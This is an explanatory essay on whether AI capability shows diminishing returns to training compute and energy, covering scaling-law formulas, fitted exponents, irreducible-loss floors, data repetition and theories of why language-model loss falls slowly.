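# Does intelligence have diminishing returns to compute and energy?

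## What diminishing returns to compute and energy means

In economics, an input has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less output than the one before, while other inputs stay constant. For example, each extra sack of fertiliser a farmer spreads on the same field adds less to the harvest. In artificial intelligence, the inputs in question are computation and the electricity that powers it. Developers have improved large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, largely by using more computation. Part of the debate over superintelligence (a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) is about whether adding computation will keep producing improvements. Answering that requires choosing an input, an output and a curve that relates them, and people who disagree about the answer have often chosen different ones.

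### The inputs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run (Zhao, *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Forethought's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4×10^21, 3×10^23 and 2×10^25 FLOP, an increase of about 70 times at each step. Inference compute is the number of operations a trained model uses to produce an answer. It grows with the length of the answer and the number of attempts, so a user can use more of it on one hard question, while training compute benefits every question the model receives.

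Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute counts that saving as if it were extra hardware, so a method that needs a third of the operations triples effective compute. Forethought, drawing on figures from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that physical compute grows about fourfold a year and that better methods cut the operations needed about threefold a year, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year.

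That multiplier, and therefore any figure for effective compute, depends on the size of the training run and on which old method serves as the baseline. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) operations matches the old method with C. They compared the transformer, the network design of current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Some of what is counted as progress in methods therefore appears only because training runs got bigger.

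Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy, so energy is power multiplied by time. A chip that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. The energy a run uses equals its number of operations divided by the hardware's efficiency, measured in operations per joule. If new chips double that efficiency, the same run uses half the energy, so returns to energy improve while returns to compute stay the same.

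### The outputs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% on the right token. Because text is partly unpredictable, some loss would remain with any amount of compute and data. This is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss.

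Accuracy is the share of test questions a model gets right. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where 0 is perfect. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some measures include an input, such as intelligence per watt, which divides accuracy by the power drawn while the model answers.

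### Three claims under one name

"AI has hit diminishing returns" can mean that each extra unit of compute improves AI less than the last, that recent gains fall below the established trend, or that AI is nearing a ceiling where gains stop. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

Forethought uses "diminishing returns" to mean shrinking marginal gains. Its example is OpenAI's chart for o1, in which accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line only because the compute axis is logarithmic. The blog note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* uses the term only for results worse than an extrapolation of the known scaling laws. A model that matches the extrapolation can therefore show diminishing returns under Forethought's definition but not under the note's.

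*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) combines two ideas in its title, a ceiling and shrinking gains. It fits a curve to accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and finds that each further tenfold increase in compute adds about one or two percentage points at the upper end, with an asymptote near 95%. But no score on such a test can pass 100%, so scores must eventually flatten even if the models keep improving.

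A ceiling implies that marginal gains eventually shrink, but gains can also shrink without a ceiling, because a quantity can grow ever more slowly and still pass any given level. A shortfall against the trend may be due only to one badly tuned training run.

### Three curves

The standard description of training is a power law with a floor:

L = E + A·C^(−g)

Here L is the loss, C the compute, E the irreducible loss, and g the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the reducible part shrinks. Logarithmic returns follow

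S = a + b·log10(C)

so that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same b points to the score S. For scores that cannot exceed a maximum, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute:

R = R0 + (M − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

The score starts at R0 and approaches the ceiling M. It has made half of its total gain when compute reaches Cmid, and B sets how steep the curve is.

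The values below are illustrative. The power law has E = 2, A = 1 and g = 0.1; the logarithm has a = 29.2 and b = 20.8; the logistic curve has R0 = 10, M = 90, Cmid = 10 and B = 0.5.

| Compute (multiple of starting amount) | Loss, power law with floor | Score (%), logarithm | Score (%), logistic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.00 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 2.63 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
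| 1,000 | 2.50 | 91.6 | 82.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.40 | 112.4 | 87.5 |

In the loss column, raising compute from 1 to 10 units lowers the loss by 0.21, and raising it from 10 to 100 lowers it by another 0.16. On average, each unit in the second range lowers the loss by about a thirteenth as much as a unit in the first. The exponent of 0.1 is at the upper end of the range that *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives as typical, and the paper notes that halving the loss at that exponent takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the resources. Because the formula here includes a floor, only the reducible loss halves. In the table, the reducible loss falls from 1.00 to 0.50 over the first thousandfold increase in compute, while the total loss falls by a sixth and can never go below 2.

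The logarithm has no upper limit, which is why it gives an accuracy of 112.4%. Actual accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it can follow a logarithm only for a while.

Khatri and colleagues describe their logistic curve as slow at first, then steep, then saturating, which is true per tenfold increase in compute. Per unit of compute, a logistic curve of this form has diminishing returns from the start if B is at or below 1. An early stretch in which each unit adds more than the one before occurs only if B is above 1. Many disagreements about whether a curve is "accelerating" could be settled by checking whether its horizontal axis shows compute or its logarithm.

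The two score columns agree over the first three rows, and this kind of agreement makes it hard to find a ceiling in data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both curves to two runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that adjusts a model according to rewards for its own sampled answers. Over the range they used for fitting, the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. They then extended the runs to almost twice the compute, measured in hours of processor time. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithm, while the one trained on mathematics and code bent towards a plateau. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of such training, that both formulas are good local approximations to the same dynamics. So neither a plateau nor a straight line in a fitted curve establishes whether the system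 has a ceiling. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same logistic formula to theorem proving. Its estimated ceiling was stable to about 1% when part of the data was left out, but the paper still cautions that the true asymptote is unobservable.

Even a well-supported ceiling applies only to a particular training recipe. The formula of Khatri and colleagues holds the model and the training data fixed, like the farmer's single field. When they raised the numerical precision of one layer's calculations, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Laws for loss usually describe a less restrictive case, in which the model and its training text grow along with the compute.

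### The same system on two scales

Suppose a model carries out tasks step by step. With one unit of compute it gets 90% of steps right, and each further unit halves its error rate, raising accuracy to 95%, 97.5% and then 98.75%. The gains shrink from 5 percentage points to 2.5 and then 1.25, so returns to compute diminish when measured by step accuracy.

Now score the same four versions by the longest task they finish half the time. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one error ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. Setting that equal to a success rate s and solving for the length gives the formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

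H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At s = 0.5, the four versions can complete about 6.6, 13.5, 27.4 and 55.1 steps. The gains are now 6.9, 13.9 and 27.7, so the returns are increasing. The models, their compute and their ranking are the same. Only the scale has changed, through a monotone function, which never reverses the order of two scores.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is a simplification. In their experiments, accuracy per step fell as tasks went on, partly because models without a reasoning phase made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

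A larger reservation is that the imaginary model's error halves with every added unit of compute, whereas under a power law, error halves each time compute is multiplied by some factor. If the error rate falls as C^(−g), the horizon grows roughly as C^g, which still means diminishing returns per unit for any g below 1. At g = 0.5, doubling the horizon takes four times the compute. Sinha and colleagues set out to explain exponential growth over calendar time, during which compute was also multiplying. Measuring capability by task length can therefore still show diminishing returns. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a family of models on addition problems and found that doubling the number of parameters raised the characteristic problem size they could handle by a factor of only about 1.61.

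Composite indices carry the same ambiguity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model. They assume that a model's result on each test is a logistic function of its capability minus the test's difficulty, and then solve for both. The data fix the resulting scale only up to a shift and a stretch, and a different assumed function would bend it. They also relate their capability score K to measured time horizons:

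time horizon = exp(3.69·K − 4.58)

The best models gained about 0.55 units of K a year. This progress is linear when measured in K but exponential when measured by the horizon, which multiplied by about 7.6 every year.

Some findings hold even when the output is rescaled. A model that falls short of the trend on one scale falls short on any other, provided the trend line is converted the same way and not refitted afterwards. A ceiling in the interior of a scale also remains. For example, a model stuck at 95% step accuracy is stuck at a horizon of 13.5 steps. A ceiling at the edge of a scale may disappear, because the horizon grows without limit as step accuracy approaches 100%. Whether each unit of compute adds less output than the last depends on the scale. The question "Does intelligence have diminishing returns to compute?" therefore has an answer only once the output is specified, and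 the choice of output needs a reason other than the shape of the graph.

### From compute to consequences

The most obvious reason to prefer one measure of output over another is that people care about it. Prediction error, measured in nats per token, matters to them only because of what it leads to. Compute affects prediction error, prediction error affects success at tasks, and success at tasks affects value or power in the world. Each of these three relationships has its own curve.

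*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes how compute, error and task success are related. The training data determine a curve of capabilities, the loss determines a model's position on that curve, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that position. Models of different sizes with the same training text and the same loss tend to have similar abilities. However, the relationship between loss and ability varies widely between tasks and is not always predictable or even monotone, so loss can fall smoothly while one skill improves suddenly and another doesn't change. Inference compute does not work through prediction error, because the model is already trained and the extra operations are used directly for the task.

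The link from task success to value is the hardest to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that scaling laws predict technical metrics, not value to users. It cites GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws. One product decision is weak evidence, since it also depends on price and the company's other products. Forethought raises the opposite possibility, that financial returns could rise steeply enough with quality to outweigh the poor scaling of quality itself, as in a winner-takes-all contest, where a slight edge can be worth the entire prize.

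Forethought measures quality as the reciprocal of the loss. Using an early scaling law with no floor on the loss, it finds that the compute required grows as the 20th power of quality. Value would then have to rise faster than the 20th power of quality for each additional unit of compute to be worth more than the last. That condition is hard to meet, but continued investment requires much less, only that the next unit be worth more than it costs.

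## Training experiments on how prediction error falls with compute

The 20th power in Forethought's calculation comes from a scaling exponent of 0.05, which researchers at OpenAI measured in 2020. Two years later, a team at DeepMind proposed a formula with a larger exponent and a floor, meaning a minimum error that more compute cannot remove. Both formulas use training compute to predict loss on text that the model did not see in training. They differ on how quickly the returns shrink and how much error is left to remove.

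### How a scaling experiment works

The largest training runs cost too much to repeat with different settings, so developers carry out many small ones, fit a curve and extrapolate. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, offer a typical example. They trained models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and gave each model 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

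C ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Because D rose in step with N, compute rose with the square of model size. The largest run used roughly 3,000 times as much as the smallest.

The training procedure has to suit each model size. The most important setting is the learning rate, which determines how far the parameters move at each step. Ferbach and colleagues searched for good learning rates on models of up to 664 million parameters, fitted a curve to the best ones, and used it to set the rate for the larger models.

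They then fitted a formula with a floor to the final losses. They used the same floor for every optimizer they compared (an optimizer is the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) because all the models trained on the same text. AdamW, the standard optimizer, needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as their new one to reach the same loss. The new optimizer kept its advantage as the models grew, but that of Muon, a rival optimizer, shrank. A ranking of optimizers on small models may therefore not hold for large ones.

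The whole project took the equivalent of about 22 years on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Its largest run used only about 8×10^20 FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly 25,000 times as much, which is far outside the range the project measured.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell as a power law in parameters, in data and in compute. Their formula for compute had no floor:

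L = (C0/C)^0.05

where C0 is a fitted constant. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, give the other two exponents as 0.075 for parameters and 0.095 for data. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of scaling, wrote in Fortune (2025) that much of the enthusiasm for it began with this paper, which reported that some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

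The paper also covered how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found instead that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed larger models trained with comparable compute. Many large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size, as Dwyer (2026) recounts in *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*.

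The Chinchilla law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The original fit has E = 1.69 nats per token, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, the term with N is the error from having too few parameters, and the term with D is the error from having too little text.

To turn this into a law for compute, one looks for the N and D that minimise the loss for a given C = 6ND. At the minimum, moving a little compute from parameters to text no longer helps, which happens when

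a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

If a developer keeps to this balance as the budget grows, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−g), with

g = ab/(a + b) = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62 ≈ 0.154

Later work explained much of the disagreement over how to divide compute between model size and text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained very small transformers, with two layers and a context of 100 tokens. When they left out the embedding parameters (the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers), the best model size grew as C^0.74, close to Kaplan's result. When they included them, the best model size and amount of text grew at nearly the same rate, as in Chinchilla. The choice matters because embeddings can make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones. In the models of Ferbach and colleagues, they are nearly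 half the parameters of the 186-million-parameter model but only a tenth of the 2.6-billion one. For the same increase in compute, model size therefore grows 14-fold with embeddings and 25-fold without them.

Barkeshli and colleagues also refitted the same formula to 240 of the original Chinchilla runs and got E = 1.82 and a compute exponent of 0.178. A small neural network, fitted to the runs without assuming any formula, gave an exponent of 0.16 and predicted held-out runs with about half the formula's squared error. They also found that the exponent for data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 depending on model size, so the Chinchilla law's single data exponent is an average over runs that behaved differently.

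The general shape of the curve is better established than its constants. In their own experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves, which level off much more abruptly. When they fitted loss against the amount of data, the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times lower. So within the measured range, loss approaches its floor gradually.

### What halving the error costs

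If a quantity falls as C^(−g), halving it takes 2^(1/g) times the compute. The exponents above give very different bills:

| Fit | Exponent | What falls | Share removed by tenfold compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Kaplan, no floor | 0.05 | Total loss | 11% | 1,050,000 times |
| Chinchilla, original | 0.154 | Reducible loss | 30% | 90 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, neural network | 0.16 | Reducible loss | 31% | 76 times |
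| Barkeshli and colleagues, Chinchilla formula | 0.178 | Reducible loss | 34% | 49 times |

If physical compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a 90-fold increase takes a little over three years and a millionfold increase takes ten.

However, the rows halve different quantities. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original formula gives 0.08 nats for the parameter term and 0.16 for the data term. Adding the floor of 1.69 brings the total loss to 1.94, of which only 13% is reducible. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible part from 0.25 to 0.17, but the total only from 1.94 to 1.86, a fall of 4%. Kaplan's law, which has no floor, gives an 11% fall in the total for every tenfold increase in compute, however low the loss already is.

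At this scale, the Chinchilla law predicts a smaller improvement in total loss, despite its larger exponent. It predicts faster improvement only in the part of the error that a model can still learn to avoid. Under this law, no amount of compute could halve the total loss, because half of 1.94 is far below the floor.

### The dispute over small exponents

Coveney and Succi compare language models with computer simulations, their own field. For a common type of simulation on a one-dimensional grid, halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many grid points. With Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, it takes four times as many samples. For language models, they assume an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous. At that exponent, halving the loss takes 1,024 times as much compute, as mentioned earlier. They conclude that making these models reliable enough for science by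 scaling them up is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

They acknowledge that language is a much harder problem than those simulations. They treat a text of 100 ten-letter words as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where a grid method would have to be far more accurate than any in use to match an exponent of 0.1. They therefore object that the improvement is too slow in absolute terms to be practical, not that language models learn badly given the difficulty of the task.

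They also concede that loss is not a true measure of error. Zero error in a simulation means the right answer, but pushing a language model's loss too low can make its results worse, and a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. This weakens their conclusion considerably, because reliability in scientific work depends on whether finished answers are correct, and they calculate the compute needed for it from loss, which they accept is only loosely connected to correctness.

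Critics have focused on the missing floor. A power law with a floor is a curve on logarithmic axes, so a straight line fitted to it has too shallow a slope. Barkeshli and colleagues showed this with six Pythia models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. They expect the same bias in another published exponent, 0.07, which also came from a fit without a floor.

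Succi, Coveney and Hansen replied to another group's version of this objection in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (June 2026). They accept that there may be a floor but argue that it leaves the practical outlook no better. Their argument uses a "running" exponent, the percentage fall in total loss for each 1% increase in resources. For a power law with a floor it equals

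running exponent = g·(L − E)/L

As the loss L nears its floor E, the gap L − E shrinks, and so does the running exponent. In one analysis, the exponent starts at 1/3 and falls to between 0.05 and 0.1 for models much smaller than today's largest.

Their calculation expresses the floor as a fraction of the loss at a size of one, which for model size means a single parameter. No scaling law applies at that size, so their fractions are hard to interpret. But the original Chinchilla constants lead to the same conclusion. The parameter term is smaller than the floor in any model with more than about 10 million parameters. At Chinchilla's size, the running exponent for compute is 0.154 × 0.13, or about 0.02, which is lower than Kaplan's 0.05.

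The reply is right about total loss. But the running exponent can be low either because a model is learning slowly or because it has little left to learn. For example, a model that predicts tosses of a fair coin can do no better than give heads and tails equal probability. Its loss is then 0.69 nats per toss and its running exponent is zero. The exponent is also zero for a model that has stopped improving early, so we can't use it alone to determine whether scaling has failed.

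The critics have shown that fits without a floor understate how fast the reducible loss shrinks, but even with the most favourable exponent in the table, halving that loss takes 49 times the compute. Succi and his co-authors have shown that scaling will not bring the total loss much lower with an acceptable amount of compute. Their stronger claim, that this makes scaling unsustainable, needs evidence about how much a further reduction of a hundredth of a nat is worth, which neither side's curves provide.

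### How near current models are to the floor

Models split text into tokens in different ways, so their losses per token are hard to compare. Researchers therefore often report loss in bits per byte of text. One byte is roughly one English letter, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, needed an estimate of the floor to work out how much of a model's error comes from gaps in its knowledge. For experiments on educational web text, in which a model sees at most 512 bytes of context, they extrapolated from the losses of published models and worked with a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model they tested in this setting, Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a loss of 0.638. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, from another Chinese developer, had 0.682. (A base model is one that has not yet had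 the further training that makes it an assistant.)

If the irreducible loss is 0.593 bits per byte, no later model of any size could reduce the average prediction error on this text by more than 7% from Kimi's level. At the original Chinchilla exponent, ten times as much compute would reduce the loss by about 0.013 bits per byte.

The paper's other estimate shows how little we can rely on such a figure. The researchers collected web pages from August 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and gave the models up to 1,024 tokens of context. They took 28 sets of models from five families, none with more than about 15 billion parameters, and fitted a separate size curve to each family, with the same floor for all of them. They then refitted the curves with a range of other floors and kept every floor that fitted nearly as well as the best one.

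| Web text from August 2026 | Bits per byte |
|---|---:|
| Lowest floor kept | 0.375 |
| Best-fitting floor | 0.458 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, measured | 0.481 |
| Kimi-K2-Base, measured | 0.491 |
| Highest floor kept | 0.508 |

The highest estimate of the floor is above the losses of both measured models, which is impossible for a true floor, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues capped the range at DeepSeek's loss. The reducible share of that loss is 5% at the best-fitting floor, but it could be anywhere from almost nothing to 22%. The researchers call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their work.

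The Chinchilla fits also leave the floor and the exponent uncertain, because a higher floor with a steeper curve can pass through nearly the same points as a lower floor with a shallower one. Raising the floor, E, from 1.69 to 1.82 and refitting the other constants barely changes the predicted loss of a model of Chinchilla's size, but it reduces the learnable part of that loss, the amount above the floor, from 0.25 to 0.16 nats.

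The floor also depends on the type of model and how much context it has. More context makes the next word easier to predict, which is probably one reason why the two estimates by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues differ. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their two-layer transformers and got an E of 2.80 nats per token. Their text and tokens differed from Chinchilla's, so the two values of E are not strictly comparable. But a model limited to 100 tokens of context can't use anything earlier in the document, and the fit includes the resulting error in E as if it were irreducible. A model with a different design may therefore get below a fitted floor.

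*Coupled Scaling* (2026) proposes ways to tell such cases apart. If longer training restores the earlier slope, the flattening came from a temporary bottleneck. If structurally different approaches all level off at the same loss, irreducible noise becomes a more plausible cause, but only if the measurements cover a wide enough range of resources. The estimates for August's web text lack that range because they depend on models far smaller than the two whose distance from the floor is in question.

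### When the text runs out

All these laws assume that the supply of text grows with the budget. Under the Chinchilla balance, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for roughly ten times as much text. If the text stays fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term in the original formula stays at 0.16 nats, so even an infinitely large model can't reach a loss below 1.85 nats, which is 0.16 above the irreducible loss.

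The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) allowed for the declining value of repetition by replacing the number of tokens in the Chinchilla law with an effective number:

effective tokens = U·(1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly the benefit of repetition declines. If R* is 15, for example, four passes over the same text help as much as 3.7U tokens of fresh text, and 16 passes help as much as 10.5U. At that value of R*, no number of passes helps more than 16U tokens of fresh text would.

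In this formula, the gain from another pass can shrink towards zero, but another pass never makes the model worse. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to overfit, learning peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text, and its loss on new text rises. To measure this effect, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. They compared each result with what the Chinchilla law would give if every repeated token were new. The gap grew more than in proportion to the number of extra passes, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller collections of text.

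The simplest version of their formula adds one term to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U·(1 + R))^b + P·R·N/U

The data term counts repeated tokens as new, but each extra pass adds a penalty equal to a fitted constant, P, times the number of parameters per unique token. A version with four constants lets the penalty grow more than proportionally with the number of passes and with model size. Even the one-constant version fitted better than the effective-token formula, including on the data that Muennighoff and colleagues published.

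Lovelace and colleagues also used each formula to predict the best model size and number of passes for a given amount of text and compute, and then trained models with those settings. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens, with the four-constant version of the new formula. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Formula used to choose the run | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
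|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1×10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 1×10^19 | Effective tokens | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 1×10^19 | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2×10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2×10^19 | Effective tokens | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2×10^19 | Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Doubling the compute made the model worse for a developer who followed the Chinchilla law or the effective-token formula. Under the new formula, the developer spent the extra compute on a larger model and fewer passes over the text, and the loss fell by about 0.04 nats. Extra compute therefore still helped when text was scarce, but only if the developer divided it well between model size and passes.

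The size of the penalty also depends on the training method. Weight decay, a standard technique, discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero during training. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it to ten times its usual strength, the overfitting constant fell by about 70%.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the largest models. The experiments in the table used between 0.8 and 4.4 parameters per unique token, whereas Chinchilla had 0.05. Under the one-constant formula, an extra pass over the data would do 16 to 88 times less harm at Chinchilla's ratio than in those runs. A developer with trillions of tokens could probably repeat its data a few times with little harm, but this study included no models near that scale.

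Another option is to train several models separately and average their predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in which such groups could outperform a single larger model when the training text was heavily reused. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal training compute, most groups had a higher loss than one larger model, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

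## Theories of why error falls so slowly

Under the original Chinchilla law, halving a language model's reducible loss takes about 90 times the training compute. Theorists disagree about whether loss falls this slowly because of the text itself or because of how current models learn from it. A better learning method could make each tenfold increase in compute reduce the loss by more, but only if current methods are the cause.

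Most of the theories predict an exponent for either model size or the amount of training text. The exponent for compute follows from those two exponents, and if they are equal, it is half their value.

### Dividing the data into cells

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) treat a neural network as approximating an unknown function piece by piece. Suppose the function has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, so the possible inputs fill a d-dimensional cube.

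1. Cut the cube into small cells with sides of length s. There are N = s^(−d) cells, so a model with a fixed number of parameters per cell has a size proportional to N.
2. Give each cell a single constant value. If the function changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the error in a cell is at most λ times the cell's diagonal, which is s√d. The squared error is then at most λ²s²d, which is proportional to s².
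3. Because s = N^(−1/d), the squared error falls as N^(−2/d).
4. Now fit a sloping plane in each cell instead of a constant. If the function is smooth, the error in a cell is proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

The last step applies to networks built from ReLUs, simple units whose combined output is made of flat pieces. It also applies to the loss of language models, because when errors are small, the loss above the floor is proportional to the square of the error.

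For real data, d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a data point among those that actually occur. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it.

If d is 40, the exponent for model size is 0.1, and halving the reducible loss takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many parameters. If d is 100, the exponent is 0.04 and halving takes 2^25, or about 34 million times as many. But a high dimension also means the loss can keep falling smoothly over a huge range of model sizes, because halving the side of every cell at d = 40 takes about a trillion times as many cells.

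Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training small networks to imitate randomly generated ones with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' internal activity, and their estimates closely matched 4 divided by the measured exponent. The formula also fitted a simple image classifier, but it fitted a small version of GPT-2 less well. The exponent for language models at the time, 0.076, implied a dimension of about 53, while the measured dimension was at least 90.

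This is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, and the exponent can be higher when the function being learned has a simple structure. For example, when the target was a sum of two functions with three inputs each, the loss fell at the rate predicted for three dimensions, not six. But the gap for language is wider under the Chinchilla fit, which includes a floor on the loss. Its model-size exponent of 0.34 would correspond to a dimension of only 12. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that the theory applies to text, since text consists of discrete tokens with no obvious continuous space to divide.

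*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, by Succi and his co-authors, uses the formula to argue that any dataset with a dimension above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1, and that rough, irregular data would lower it further. But the formula gives only a lower limit, so the exponent can be higher. Sharma and Kaplan do expect the exponent to be close to that limit for functions without special structure, but their GPT-2 result suggests that language has such structure.

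### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which it learns in order of how often they help predict the training text. If the n-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to n^(−(1+a)), then once a model has learned the first n skills, the combined frequency of the rest is proportional to n^(−a). If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to model size N, so the loss falls as N^(−a). Returns diminish because each new skill is useful less often than the one before. The theory also explains how a single ability can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

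The theory is less accurate about training time. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss falls with the number of training steps with an exponent of a/(1 + a), or 0.25 using Chinchilla's 0.34 for a. When a model sees each piece of text once, steps and text grow together, so we can compare this with the measured exponents for text, which are 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in the refit by Barkeshli and colleagues. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the theory usually underestimates this exponent. The paper proposes a variant, the Domino model, whose equal exponents for model size and training steps are closer to published results.

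Michaud and colleagues sorted a language model's predictions into skills using its gradients, the signals that adjust its parameters in training. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills were roughly consistent with the scaling exponent. But that exponent is probably too low because it came from a fit that assumed no floor on error, so the agreement may be partly accidental.

### More text makes longer context useful

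In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the exponent for training text from two measurable properties of the text. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. With n earlier tokens, the uncertainty exceeds its long-run minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. At a distance of n tokens, its strength is proportional to n^(−β).

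A model can learn such a link only if it stands out from chance. In a sample of P tokens, chance fluctuations are proportional to P^(−1/2), so the greatest distance at which a link is detectable, n*, satisfies

(n*)^(−β) ≈ P^(−1/2), which gives n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining error comes from the context it can't yet use:

L − E ≈ (n*)^(−γ) ≈ P^(−γ/(2β))

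| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent for text | Text needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TinyStories (AI-written short stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 42 times |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 136 times |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style models on each collection. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margin of error, although no constant in the formula had been fitted to those learning curves. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to the results afterward.

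But the useful context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. The largest current models train on trillions of tokens and can have contexts of over 100,000 tokens. In WikiText, the links between tokens also weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. Under the theory, the exponent could therefore change once a training set is large enough to make longer context useful.

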